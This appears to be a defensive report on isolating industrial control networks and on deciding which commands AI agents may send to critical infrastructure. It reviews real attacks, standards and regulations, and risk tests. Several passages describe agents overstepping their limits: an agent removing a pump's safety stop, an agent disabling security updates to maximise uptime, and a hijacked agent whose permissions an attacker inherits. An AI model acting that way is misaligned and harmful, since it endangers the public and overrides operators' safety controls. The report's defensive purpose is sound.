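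No public evidence shows that the attackers reached the controls. The shutdown lasted five days largely because the operator couldn't be sure they hadn't. An operator that could disconnect its control network and trust that it was isolated might have kept pumping, although it would also have needed a way to record whose fuel it was moving while the office systems were down.

Ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019. The company refused to pay and switched many plants to manual operation. Its smelters kept running at close to normal levels, but the division that presses aluminium into shaped parts managed only about half its usual output in the first week. The company put the cost for the first half of the year at 550 to 650 million kroner, roughly $70m, most of it in that division. Manual operation probably helped the pressing plants less because their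 staff need to know what each customer ordered, whereas a smelter makes much the same metal every day.

In 2025, attackers broke into at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and damaged the remote terminal units, which carry readings and commands between a site and its grid operator. They loaded corrupted firmware onto some units, making them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. The farms kept generating power but lost contact with their grid operators. CERT Polska reports that the attack did not affect the stability of the national grid, and that even losing the output of all 30 sites would not have endangered it at the time.

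The attack forced the sites to run without communications, and most of the important functions kept working. But the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. At two sites they disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and disconnect the faulty equipment. A farm that keeps generating without a working relay may be less safe than one that has stopped. The attackers also gave other communication devices new passwords and unreachable network addresses to slow down repairs. Substations like these usually have no staff, so someone probably had to drive to each one.

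The smaller heat plant recovered because it had backups. The intruders had put its PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password. At about 7.30 a.m., half an hour after the attack took effect, staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the saved programs. CERT Polska found that the intruders stayed in the network until about 10.10. Cutting the plant's mobile link first would have removed any risk that they could stop the same controllers again.

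Politicians described the danger very differently. The Moscow Times' *Poland Accuses Russia of Launching Major Cyberattack on Energy Grid* (2026) quotes a deputy prime minister saying Poland came "very close to a blackout". In the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026), the prime minister's office said there was no blackout or other negative consequence. CERT Polska's technical findings are much closer to the second account. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar number only for customers who get heat from the larger plant, where security software blocked the malware.

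Sources also disagree about who carried out the attack, although every suspect is Russian. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The FBI has linked that group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, which the UK and EU member states blame for the attack. ESET instead named Sandworm, a group tied to Russian military intelligence, with medium confidence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia’s Sandworm*. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* also points to Sandworm, with moderate confidence. CERT Polska considers the similarities to Sandworm's malware too weak to establish who was responsible. It also thinks a language model probably wrote most of one destructive script, which the attackers used against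 a manufacturing company on the same day.

### CI Fortify as an operating plan

CISA launched CI Fortify on 5 May 2026. It asks operators to assume that in a crisis their outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to their OT. Under those conditions, operators should be able to run safely in isolation for weeks to months, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). The programme isn't binding, but the law firm expects regulators, insurers and courts to refer to it after an incident.

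The operator first identifies its vital systems, the smallest set of systems and networks needed to deliver a critical service. It then identifies its critical customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a target for what they must receive. The water works, which normally supplies 40 cubic metres an hour, might promise 15 to a hospital and a few neighbourhoods. At that rate it may need to run only one filter line and one pump.

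The target also determines how much stock the works must hold. If the works adds 2 grams of chlorine to each cubic metre, treating 15 cubic metres an hour uses 720 grams a day. A 68-kilogram cylinder then lasts about 94 days, compared with only 35 days at normal output. A works that expects to supply the whole town for three months in isolation needs three cylinders, or a supplier that still takes orders by telephone.

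The Australian Signals Directorate's July 2026 guide to isolation, *CI Fortify*, describes a fictional electricity transmission company that cuts its links in five steps as the threat grows. The last column applies those steps to the 40 batteries.

| Step | What the company cuts | What the battery operator would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Repairs from home |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own buildings | Repairs from the office |
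| 3 | All connections between OT and other networks | Live data for office staff and their AI tools |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other OT networks | Routine data exchange with neighbouring operators |
| 5 | Every remaining link | Regulation signals and dispatch orders |

An agent that works through an engineer's remote session loses access at step 1 or 2, and an agent in the office loses it at step 3. An agent on a server inside the OT network could keep its access through all five steps. An operator that uses agents should therefore add a step before the first one that shuts off every agent, wherever it runs. Staff could do this without losing dispatch if the agents' connections had their own switch.

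The guide recommends deciding in advance what triggers each step and keeping a printed copy of the plan. Operators can use the early steps to gain time, but they still have to be able to isolate completely.

### Cost and unknown dependencies

Complete isolation of every site isn't feasible for many water utilities, according to *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) from WaterISAC, the US water sector's body for sharing security information. The Australian Signals Directorate concedes the same for organisations that depend on internet-facing services or widely scattered sites. These organisations should focus on strengthening the boundary around whatever must stay connected and on being able to rebuild vital systems quickly.

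The guide acknowledges that the work will take time and money but gives no figures. The sites that need the most work may be the least able to afford it. Dragos notes that wind, solar and battery sites operate on tighter margins than large power stations, need extensive remote access, and are often too small for security rules to apply. Owners also tend to install the same configuration at every site, so an attacker who learns it at one site can repeat the attack at others.

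Unknown dependencies are harder to plan for. Some, such as a login server in the office, show up as soon as a site is isolated, but others take weeks to appear. A program may need to contact its maker's licence server once a month, or a digital certificate may expire on day 40, and an afternoon's test would find neither problem. Before a crisis, an operator that plans for three months of isolation should look up every expiry date and run at least one test longer than the shortest licence period.

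Other operators will be isolating at the same time, and the guide warns that they will compete for the same vendors, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. A plan that counts on a contractor arriving within a day may fail when 40 plants isolate at once, even if it works for one.

Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine (*CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*) that attackers often get in through trusted connections or stolen credentials long before anyone decides to disconnect. He said an operator with no controls inside its own network therefore can't rely on disconnection alone. Xage sells such controls, but the attack on the Polish heat plant supports his point, since the intruders had been in its network for over a week. CISA partly agrees. SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical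 Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* describes recovery as the programme's second main capability, for cases where isolation fails.

### Permanent isolation or isolation on demand?

For scattered sites, permanent isolation costs far more than the ability to disconnect when necessary. Staffing one post day and night takes about five full-time employees. At £50,000 each, staffing the 40 battery sites would cost £10m a year, and the batteries would also lose their income from regulation.

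Suppose instead that the operator spends £1m a year on building and testing the ability to isolate, and sends people to the sites only while they are disconnected. At £300 a shift, three shifts a day at 40 sites cost £36,000 a day. Two weeks of isolation a year would cost £504,000, for a total of about £1.5m. Isolation on demand stays cheaper until the sites spend about 250 days a year disconnected. This assumes the operator can find 120 qualified people a day at short notice, which may be harder than covering the cost.

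But isolation on demand only works if it happens in time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to disconnect < time the attacker needs

Human intruders have often left defenders plenty of time to respond. At the Polish heat plant, they began exploring on 18 December and did no damage until the 29th. At the larger plant, suspicious activity began in March. An agent could leave much less time. Booz Allen's 16-minute laboratory run is weak evidence about real attacks, but it suggests how fast a disconnection plan might have to be. If an alarm sounds after five minutes, staff take 15 to confirm it and reach a manager, and disconnecting takes another ten, the plan takes half an hour, which is too slow to stop a 16-minute attack.

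Half of that time is spent deciding, and the easiest improvement is to let the operator on shift disconnect without asking anyone. If the operator can act within two minutes of the alarm, using a switch in the control room, the whole sequence takes about eight minutes. In return, the company has to accept some false alarms, and it mustn't punish an operator for disconnecting over one, or the next operator will call the manager first.

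Automatic disconnection would be faster still, but attackers could exploit it. At the Polish wind and solar farms, the attackers had to damage equipment site by site to cut communications. If all 40 batteries disconnected themselves whenever they detected suspicious traffic, an attacker could disconnect them all just by sending some. Automatic disconnection is much safer for the agents' own links, because a false alarm there interrupts optimisation for a few hours and leaves the regulation signal running.

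An operator can avoid the race by isolating its sites when a government warns of a coming campaign, because it then doesn't need to notice the intrusion first. It will sometimes pay for days of isolation when no attack comes, at £36,000 a day in the battery example. Early isolation also gains little if the intruder has already left a program inside.

Permanent separation makes the most sense where sites can coordinate without a live connection. Maintenance records can be delivered later by hand, so an operator gains little by keeping a live connection for them and relying on being able to cut it within 16 minutes. A battery that earns revenue by responding to a two-second signal has to stay connected most of the time, so it needs local limits and a tested fallback that still work if nobody disconnects it in time.

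## What existing rules and guidance already keep separate

Most existing rules separate machines according to what they do and what would happen if they failed. Few mention AI, so an agent faces the same limits as any other program that needs a connection. For example, a rule that blocks all incoming traffic to a controller also blocks an agent's commands. But rules that permit a connection usually leave the plant to decide what an agent may do with it.

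### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, provides the usual method. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it compulsory. The NCSC points operators to part 3-2 of the series for assessing risk. At the water works, the method would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers draw a boundary around the system, from the chlorine sensor to the historian, and estimate the worst that could happen if someone took control of it.
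2. They group assets with similar security needs into zones. Part 3-2 separates control equipment from office systems, and safety equipment from ordinary control. It also recommends separate zones for wireless devices, devices connected over outside networks, and equipment that people plug in temporarily, such as a technician's laptop.
3. They define a conduit for each path between zones and list what it may carry. The conduit from the historian to the office might carry readings out and nothing in.
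4. They set a target security level for each zone and conduit, compare it with what the equipment achieves, and add protection until it meets the target.

The third step would probably have exposed the purchasing agent's path to the dosing pump, because someone would have had to justify the historian's permission to write to the SCADA software.

The four security levels describe increasingly capable attackers. Part 3-3 of the series lists the capabilities a control system must have at each level, including network separation.

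| Security level | What the zone should withstand | Network separation the system must support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidents and casual misuse | Separation by settings, such as VLANs |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means and general skills | Separate physical equipment for control and other networks |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with control-system skills and moderate resources | Also, running without services from other networks |
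| 4 | The same skills with extensive resources and strong motivation | Also, isolating critical control networks from other control networks |

AI agents make it harder to choose a level, because the scale assumes that control-system skills are scarce. In *PLCBench*, the best agent supplied many of those skills. Someone with general skills and a capable agent may therefore resemble a level 3 attacker more than a level 2 one. An operator who chose level 2 because few intruders understood the equipment should reconsider.

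### Keeping safety systems independent

IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems in the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining. A plant that hasn't built its ordinary control system to the same standard must keep that system separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system.

Suppose a fault in ordinary control at the chlorine store releases gas once every ten years, and the separate shut-off fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, an uncontrolled leak happens about once in 1,000 years. But if an agent can change both systems, one mistake or malicious instruction can release the gas and disable the shut-off, so the interval between uncontrolled leaks could be much closer to ten years.

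The standard also caps the credit a plant can take for a protective function in an ordinary control system, which can count as reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most. The same cap would presumably apply to an agent that watches for leaks through that system, however well it performed in tests.

A safety system can be independent of the control system without an air gap. It may send its status to the control room, and many plants use one engineering workstation for both systems. Under IEC 61511, a plant may need to disconnect programming equipment during normal operation so that a fault there can't affect the safety function. Since its second edition in 2016, the standard has also required a security risk assessment of the safety system. That assessment should include any agent on the workstation, even one that only helps engineers write ordinary control programs.

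IEC 61508, the parent standard, has a narrow provision on AI, which recommends against using it to correct faults in safety software above the lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels. A manufacturer can depart from that recommendation with justification, but the standard gives a plant little support for putting an agent inside the safety logic.

### Nuclear plants: data flows outward

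The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, in March 2009. It requires nuclear plant operators to protect digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response, along with supporting systems whose failure could affect those functions. According to the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), operators must provide "high assurance" of protection against attacks up to the design-basis threat, the attacker that a plant's security has to withstand.

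That 2010 document is Regulatory Guide 5.71, which describes one acceptable way to comply. It sorts systems into five defensive levels, from the internet at level 0 to the most important plant systems at level 4. Data may flow only one way, from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2. A system may not start communication with a system at a more protected level.

At a plant built this way, an agent in the offices can read copies of plant data but can't send a setpoint to the reactor's control systems. The one-way flow doesn't limit what an agent installed at level 4 could do there, so the plant would have to keep such an agent out through other controls, such as rules on what software staff may install.

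The guide isn't binding, and a plant can propose another method. But each operator must have a cybersecurity plan approved by the NRC and follow it. NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* announced the guide's first revision in 2023, which added references to industry advice on identifying important digital equipment. In that revision, the NRC treats "high assurance" as equivalent to "reasonable assurance", which is a weaker standard than the term "high assurance" suggests.

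In 2014, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, asked the NRC to narrow the rule's scope, mainly to digital equipment that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC rejected the request in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. The scope matters for AI agents because they could reach a reactor's safety equipment through a supporting system that seems harmless by itself.

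A newer rule, 10 CFR 73.110, offers an alternative that gives more weight to the possible consequences of an attack. The NRC first published guidance on it in *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, for reactors licensed under a new framework, Part 53. In June 2026, the NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* proposed extending that guidance to plants licensed under the older frameworks. Operators would analyse the accidents and break-ins that a cyberattack could enable, then work down to the individual systems involved. The NRC is also preparing a second revision of Guide 5.71.

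The consequence-based approach could allow more connections at a reactor whose physical design prevents a serious release even if an attacker controls its computers. But the June document is a draft for public comment, so an operator shouldn't yet base an agent's access on it.

### The North American grid and its small sites

NERC writes reliability standards for the North American grid, including a binding set on cybersecurity called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP). In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves these standards. CIP-002 sorts computer systems into high, medium and low impact. Systems at the largest control centres are high impact, and those at a power plant can be medium impact if the plant has at least 1,500 MW of capacity. All other systems in the bulk power system are low impact.

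CIP-005 requires an electronic perimeter around networked equipment in high- and medium-impact systems. Traffic from outside must pass through a defined access point that blocks everything the operator hasn't justified. A person connecting remotely must go through an intermediate system and authenticate with more than one factor. An agent could still send commands through an access point if the operator recorded a reason for the traffic.

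Owners of low-impact systems have far fewer duties. They must limit electronic access to what is necessary, control laptops and removable media, and plan for incidents. Since April 2026, CIP-003 has also required controls on vendors' remote access. These owners are exempt from the full perimeter requirements and the fixed deadlines for assessing patches. They also don't have to list each low-impact system, so an owner could connect an agent without recording every machine it might reach.

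Losing all 40 of the fictional grid's batteries at full output would remove more power than the grid holds in reserve, but the batteries may not trigger the thresholds. NERC generally counts a wind, solar or battery site as part of the bulk power system only above 75 megavolt-amperes, or about 75 MW, so each 20 MW battery would usually fall outside the CIP standards. A control room for all 40 would command 800 MW, still below the 1,500 MW at which a generator operator's control centre becomes medium impact.

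CIP-002 covers equipment whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that drafts next month's maintenance plan wouldn't meet that test, but a server that sends an agent's commands to a large power plant could. The operator would then have to protect the server to the same standard as the control system, which may be difficult if the server belongs to a cloud provider.

### Pipelines and ports

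The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began issuing cybersecurity directives to pipeline operators after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. The directives apply to operators that TSA has notified of their pipelines' critical status. These operators must segment their networks so that a compromise of IT doesn't disrupt OT, or vice versa. They must also identify every external connection to OT and describe how they defend the boundaries between zones.

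TSA requires an outcome and lets each operator propose how to achieve it. Under an approved plan, an operator could let an agent send commands as long as the plan still kept a compromised office network from disrupting the pipeline. The directives expire unless TSA renews them, which it has done repeatedly. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule for pipelines and railways.

The US Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule for ports and shipping, which took effect in July 2025, covers US-flagged vessels, offshore platforms and many port facilities. Owners must separate IT from OT networks and log and monitor the connections between them. As published, the rule gives them until July 2027 to submit a cybersecurity plan. The rule doesn't require data to flow only one way between the networks, so a port could let a planning agent send instructions to its cranes if it secured and monitored the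 link.

### European law

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services, requires "appropriate and proportionate" protection, including access control, supply-chain security and business continuity. It doesn't prescribe zones or one-way links, although its introductory text mentions network segmentation as basic good practice. Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, so a plant's obligations depend on its own country's law. The directive mentions AI mainly as a tool for detecting attacks.

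The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself, and classifies it as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. High-risk systems need risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and protection against errors and attacks, but none of these duties requires an air gap.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent is a safety component. At the water works, AI that closes the valve after a gas leak clearly is one. An agent that adjusts the chlorine dose to save money has a different purpose, but it could still count because the Act's definition also covers parts whose failure endangers people's health. The Act's introductory text suggests a narrower reading that covers only parts that directly protect people or infrastructure.

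The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, so Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) is too broad when it lists "high-autonomy agents" among the systems the Act treats as high-risk. An agent that schedules holidays for plant staff, for example, is not a safety component even if it works without supervision.

Operators have more time to settle such questions than the Act first gave them. The duties for critical infrastructure were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

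### Official guidance on AI in control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA and eight other agencies, sets the clearest official limit. It states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because such AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The document uses "safety" to mean protection from physical harm.

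The limit is clear for a gas shut-off but less so for other functions. Changing the pump's low-level stop is also a safety decision, because the stop protects equipment. Setting the chlorine dose is normally process control, but too much or too little chlorine can make people ill. The principles don't define the boundary between safety decisions and process control, so each plant has to decide which of its settings the limit covers.

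For other decisions, the agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but they don't rule it out. If AI changes control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensors or set points at which a person can intervene. They also want the plant to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly.

The agencies advise pushing data out of the control network and allowing no standing inbound access. That suits an agent that only analyses data, but not a live optimisation agent, whose commands have to enter the network. The plant would have to treat those commands as an exception, with their own conduit and checks.

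The principles also cover AI built into purchased equipment. Some OT devices now include AI that may need an internet connection. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask where the model runs, whether it can work on site, and whether they can switch it off. Operators who don't ask could connect a plant to AI when they replace a worn-out controller.

The document is voluntary and doesn't override any law. It notes that current international AI standards mostly concern IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

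### Official guidance on agents

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring, it was the alliance's first joint guidance on agents. The agencies recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

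Taken literally, that would bar agents from commanding almost any important industrial process. But elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure, recommend increasing their autonomy in stages, and ask for human approval before high-impact actions. The most consistent interpretation is that operators should start with low-risk tasks and expand an agent's role only as evidence accumulates.

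The guidance focuses on IT environments and refers readers to the December 2025 principles for governing AI in OT, so it isn't a complete set of rules for a plant. Its examples are still useful because an agent on the office network can have a path to OT.

In one example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's permissions. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, while the logs record only a trusted agent's activity. At the water works, the same attack could give the attacker access to the dosing pump as well as the bank account.

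ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend several controls that go beyond ordinary network zoning:

- The system checks an agent's permission at each request, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date.
- Each agent has its own identity and can't extend its own permissions.
- People decide in advance which actions need approval, so the agent can't classify its own action as harmless.
- Agents run in separate enclaves and can't write to the logs that record their actions.

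The agent's goal matters too. In the guidance's example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. A firewall wouldn't stop this if the agent had permission to change update settings.

The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent. Simplifying or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk. At the water works, a fixed rule that reorders chlorine when stock falls below two cylinders might do most of the purchasing agent's job.

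### Zero trust as an addition to separation

Under zero trust, a system checks identity and permission for each request instead of granting access merely because a user or device is on the right network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, applies the idea to OT.

The guide warns that air gaps can be bridged and advises against buying equipment that relies on isolation alone for security. The agencies still call segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT. They recommend separating control systems from safety systems, and letting OT send data out while allowing few incoming connections.

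Their most useful suggestion for agents is to set read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. The water works could let an agent read the tank level and write the pump speed, but not change the 10% stop level. That would have prevented the agent from cutting the number of shutdowns by removing the stop.

Many old controllers can't enforce such permissions, so the plant has to put a gateway in front of them to do the checking and close every path that bypasses it. CISA and its partners also insist on emergency access, so that a failed identity check can't prevent an operator from stopping a dangerous process.

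The guide also warns that actively scanning a network can knock old devices offline, so the agencies favour passive monitoring for such equipment. An agent asked to list plant equipment could cause an outage by scanning for it.

### Do agents need rules of their own?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants following IEC 62443 should face little risk from AI embedded in their control software. Conduits, the connections between network zones, carry only communication that the plant has explicitly allowed, so the network blocks embedded AI from contacting a server outside its zone without permission.

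Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes control equipment, similarly says that AI doesn't fundamentally change how plants should manage security. A 2024 ISA paper, described in Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT*, shows how to achieve zero-trust goals with the ISA's existing standards. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend managing AI security within established frameworks.

Mike Carr of Xona Systems, a security vendor, tells Food Engineering that companies should isolate AI tools from direct access to production equipment and have a person approve any change that AI recommends for critical infrastructure. The May 2026 guidance also supports such limits, because it warns that controls designed for human users don't always work for agents.

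Reynolds is right about unwanted connections. A conduit that carries only readings out blocks incoming commands, whether they come from a person, a script or an agent. The magazine also cites an IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. These figures fit the view that companies should first enforce the controls they already know about, but they don't show how many breaches those controls would have prevented. The breaches occurred in business systems, and the article doesn't give the share of organisations without a breach that also lacked AI access controls.

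Zoning helps less once the plant allows an agent to send commands. In the earlier example, the agent emptied the tank at permitted pumping rates, so a conduit would have passed every command. Zoning also can't stop an agent from misusing equipment in its own zone unless the plant restricts the agent's permissions there.

IEC 62443 requires control over what each user and program may do, so a plant can put many agent-specific limits into its existing security design. For example, the conduit rule for the chlorine system could include the filter's limits on the setpoint and how fast it can change. The standard doesn't set these limits, so process engineers have to choose them.

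The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. A plant with well-enforced zones doesn't need a separate security system for agents, but it must write down what each agent may change, how fast, and who can stop it. Extending ordinary segmentation duties to small sites that together amount to a large one, such as the fictional batteries, may also matter more than a new law about agents.

NIST, the US standards institute, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, but its guidance and standards are still in development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In the meantime, the firm expects the Five Eyes guidance to influence US government purchasing rules, which could make parts of that guidance compulsory for suppliers by contract.

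| Instrument | Binding? | What it separates | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Only through a contract or regulator | Zones with different security needs, including office, control and safety | Nothing specific |
| IEC 61511 | Only through a contract or regulator | Safety systems from ordinary control, to the extent independence requires | Nothing specific; its parent standard discourages AI fault correction at higher safety levels |
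| 10 CFR 73.54 and Guide 5.71 | Rule yes; guide no | Important nuclear systems; the guide uses one-way flow from the most protected levels | Nothing specific |
| NERC CIP | Yes | High- and medium-impact systems behind a perimeter; low-impact sites only limit access | Nothing specific |
| TSA pipeline directives | Yes, for operators TSA has notified | IT from OT, so that a compromise of one doesn't disrupt the other | Nothing specific |
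| Coast Guard rule | Yes | IT from OT, with monitored connections | Nothing specific |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | No fixed boundary; protection in proportion to risk | Mentions AI mainly as a security tool |
| EU AI Act | Yes; high-risk duties postponed | No network boundary | High-risk duties for AI safety components in listed infrastructure |
| AI in OT principles, December 2025 | No | AI systems from standing access into OT | No language models for safety decisions; limited control without a person |
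| Zero-trust guide, April 2026 | No | Control from safety systems, and OT from IT, with checks inside each zone | General rules that also suit agents |
| Agentic AI guidance, May 2026 | No | High-risk agents from other systems, and agents from their own logs | Low-risk tasks only; no broad access to critical systems |

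## Criteria for deciding what an agent may reach

Existing rules mostly leave operators to decide what an agent may command once a connection exists. Six tests can help. Each applies to one kind of command to one asset, because the same controller can hold both a harmless setting and a dangerous one. Passing a test supports letting an agent send the command.

Four of the six tests come from established practice. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, developed a method for assessing the worst possible harm and the weaknesses that many sites share. Process-safety engineers already check whether each safeguard is independent, and the NCSC asks whether a plant can run by hand. This report derives the other two tests, on response time and fixed rules, from safety practice and the experiments with agents, and no published method sets them out in this form. The procedure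 that combines all six tests is also this report's own synthesis, so operators should try it on a few assets before relying on it.

The NCSC also lists factors for operators to consider when they can't secure everything at once. Two of these, a device's role and its fail-safes, also matter when deciding whether an agent may reach the device. The others, current threats and the time and money a change would take, help an operator decide what to fix first, but they don't show that an agent's access is safe.

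### What is the worst credible harm?

In INL's consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), the assessment team assumes that attackers already have access, passwords, equipment and a detailed understanding of the process (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020, *CCE Phase 1*). The team then ranks events by impact, regardless of likelihood. For an agent, the equivalent assumption is that it sends the worst commands its connection allows, whether by mistake or because someone has manipulated it.

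The team scores each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria and multiplies each score by a weight. Freeman and colleagues' example is a real accident at a new power plant. The control system lost power, the oil pumps for a steam turbine failed to start, and the turbine wrecked its bearings and rotor as it slowed down. Repairs cost $12m and the plant lost $30m in income.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
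|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Number of systems affected | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost to the organisation | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total, out of 70 | | | 38 (54%) |

A weighted total can be low even when someone dies. With these weights, an accident that killed a worker but had no other effect would score 10 out of 70, far below the turbine. Organisations can change the weights, but even the highest usual weight for safety would raise that score only to 15 out of 75. Any scenario that could kill someone should therefore fail the test, whatever its total.

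The team also needs a way to decide which harms are credible. *Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) starts from the list of accident scenarios that a process plant already keeps. For each scenario, the reviewer asks whether someone in control of the plant's computers could cause it and disable every safeguard against it. Control loops, programmable safety systems and operators' responses to alarms count as hackable, while relief valves, check valves and mechanical overspeed trips do not. If at least one safeguard can't be hacked, the reviewer moves on to the next scenario.

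The water works' tank pump passes this test once it has a float switch wired to its motor. Freeman and colleagues give almost the same example, a float switch that cuts a pump's power before a tank overflows.

Marszal describes a reactor that fails. It uses hydrogen to remove impurities from a chemical, in a reaction that gives off heat. Cool hydrogen flows in between the layers of catalyst to keep the temperature down. If someone shut off that supply, the reaction would speed up as it got hotter, until the vessel and pipes melted. The two alarms are in the same control system as the valve, and the automatic trip runs on a programmable controller, so an attacker could disable all three.

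Marszal's example company requires security level 2 on the IEC 62443 scale if the worst result is a fire that kills one person, and level 4 if it is a toxic cloud that kills several people off site. Few plants could reach level 4 without expensive changes. A relief valve wouldn't protect the reactor in the example, because the danger is heat, so Marszal adds an analogue copy of the trip, with its own temperature sensor and a relay that cuts power to the shut-off valve. Software alone can then no longer cause the accident, and the reactor passes.

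### Can people respond before the harm is irreversible?

A command passes this test if:

time until an independent alarm + time to check it + time to act < time until irreversible harm

Safety engineers apply a similar condition before they rely on an operator. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) counts human intervention as a safeguard only if staff have time to shut off the equipment by hand. Course material from Purdue University also requires a proper alarm, a constantly staffed location where it can be heard, and trained staff with a written procedure.

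The water works' tank can meet this criterion if the works adds a second level sensor with its own alarm at 40%. In the earlier example, the tank started 70% full and emptied in 84 minutes with the pump at full speed. The new alarm would sound after 36 minutes, leaving 48 minutes to respond. If an operator needs 20 minutes to check the alarm and five to stop the pump, they finish with 23 minutes to spare.

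There is no margin left if the agent makes the same mistake at two tanks. One operator would need 50 minutes to deal with both, but the second tank would run dry after 48. The works should therefore measure its response time in a drill with the smallest night shift and more than one fault.

An agent should not have direct control of a generator's circuit breaker, because closing it while the generator is out of step with the grid can damage the machine in a fraction of a second, before any operator could react. An agent could still advise on when to start the generator, but the command to close the breaker has to go through equipment that checks the timing itself and that the agent can't change.

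### Is the asset an independent protection layer?

An independent protection layer is a safeguard that still works when the control system and the other safeguards have failed. Under the rules that Purdue University teaches, it must be designed for the particular hazard, cut the risk at least tenfold, and be independent of the original cause, and the plant must be able to check that it works. A layer that an agent can change is no longer independent of the agent's mistakes.

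The chlorine setpoint passes if the water works doesn't count it as a safeguard. The gas shut-off fails. Alarm limits are easier to overlook, but they fail too, because many plants count an operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer. An agent that raises an alarm limit to reduce nuisance alarms weakens that layer without touching the safety system.

It can be hard to tell which protection layers are independent. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, examines a vessel that could burst if overfilled. If the level controller causes the overfilling, the high-level alarm gets no credit because it depends on the same controller. A separate pressure controller could vent the vessel, but under strict rules it gets no credit either because it runs in the same control system. Beedle considers this too cautious, since a random fault is very unlikely to disable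 both controllers if they use separate circuit cards.

That argument is reasonable for random faults but not for agents, because an agent with permission to write to both controllers could defeat both, whichever cards they use. O'Brien (2023), in *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks*, makes the same point about attackers, who can disable several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

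### How many sites does one connection expose?

INL's method emphasises equipment that an organisation uses in many places. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a utility that buys all its remote terminal units from one vendor to simplify maintenance. An attack that worked on one unit could work on all of them, and the utility might not have enough staff to replace them. They also describe a worm that could spread between smart meters and use their disconnect function to cut off customers.

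An agent that controls only one of the fictional grid's 20 MW batteries passes, because the grid can easily cover the loss of one battery. An agent that controls all 40 fails, because stopping them together at full power would remove 800 MW, twice the grid's 400 MW reserve.

The swing could be twice as large if the agent made the batteries charge rather than stop. Each battery would then go from supplying 20 MW to drawing 20 MW, a change of 40 MW. To stay within the reserve, the operator could let the agent command nine batteries, which together can swing by 360 MW, and leave the other 31 to a fixed program.

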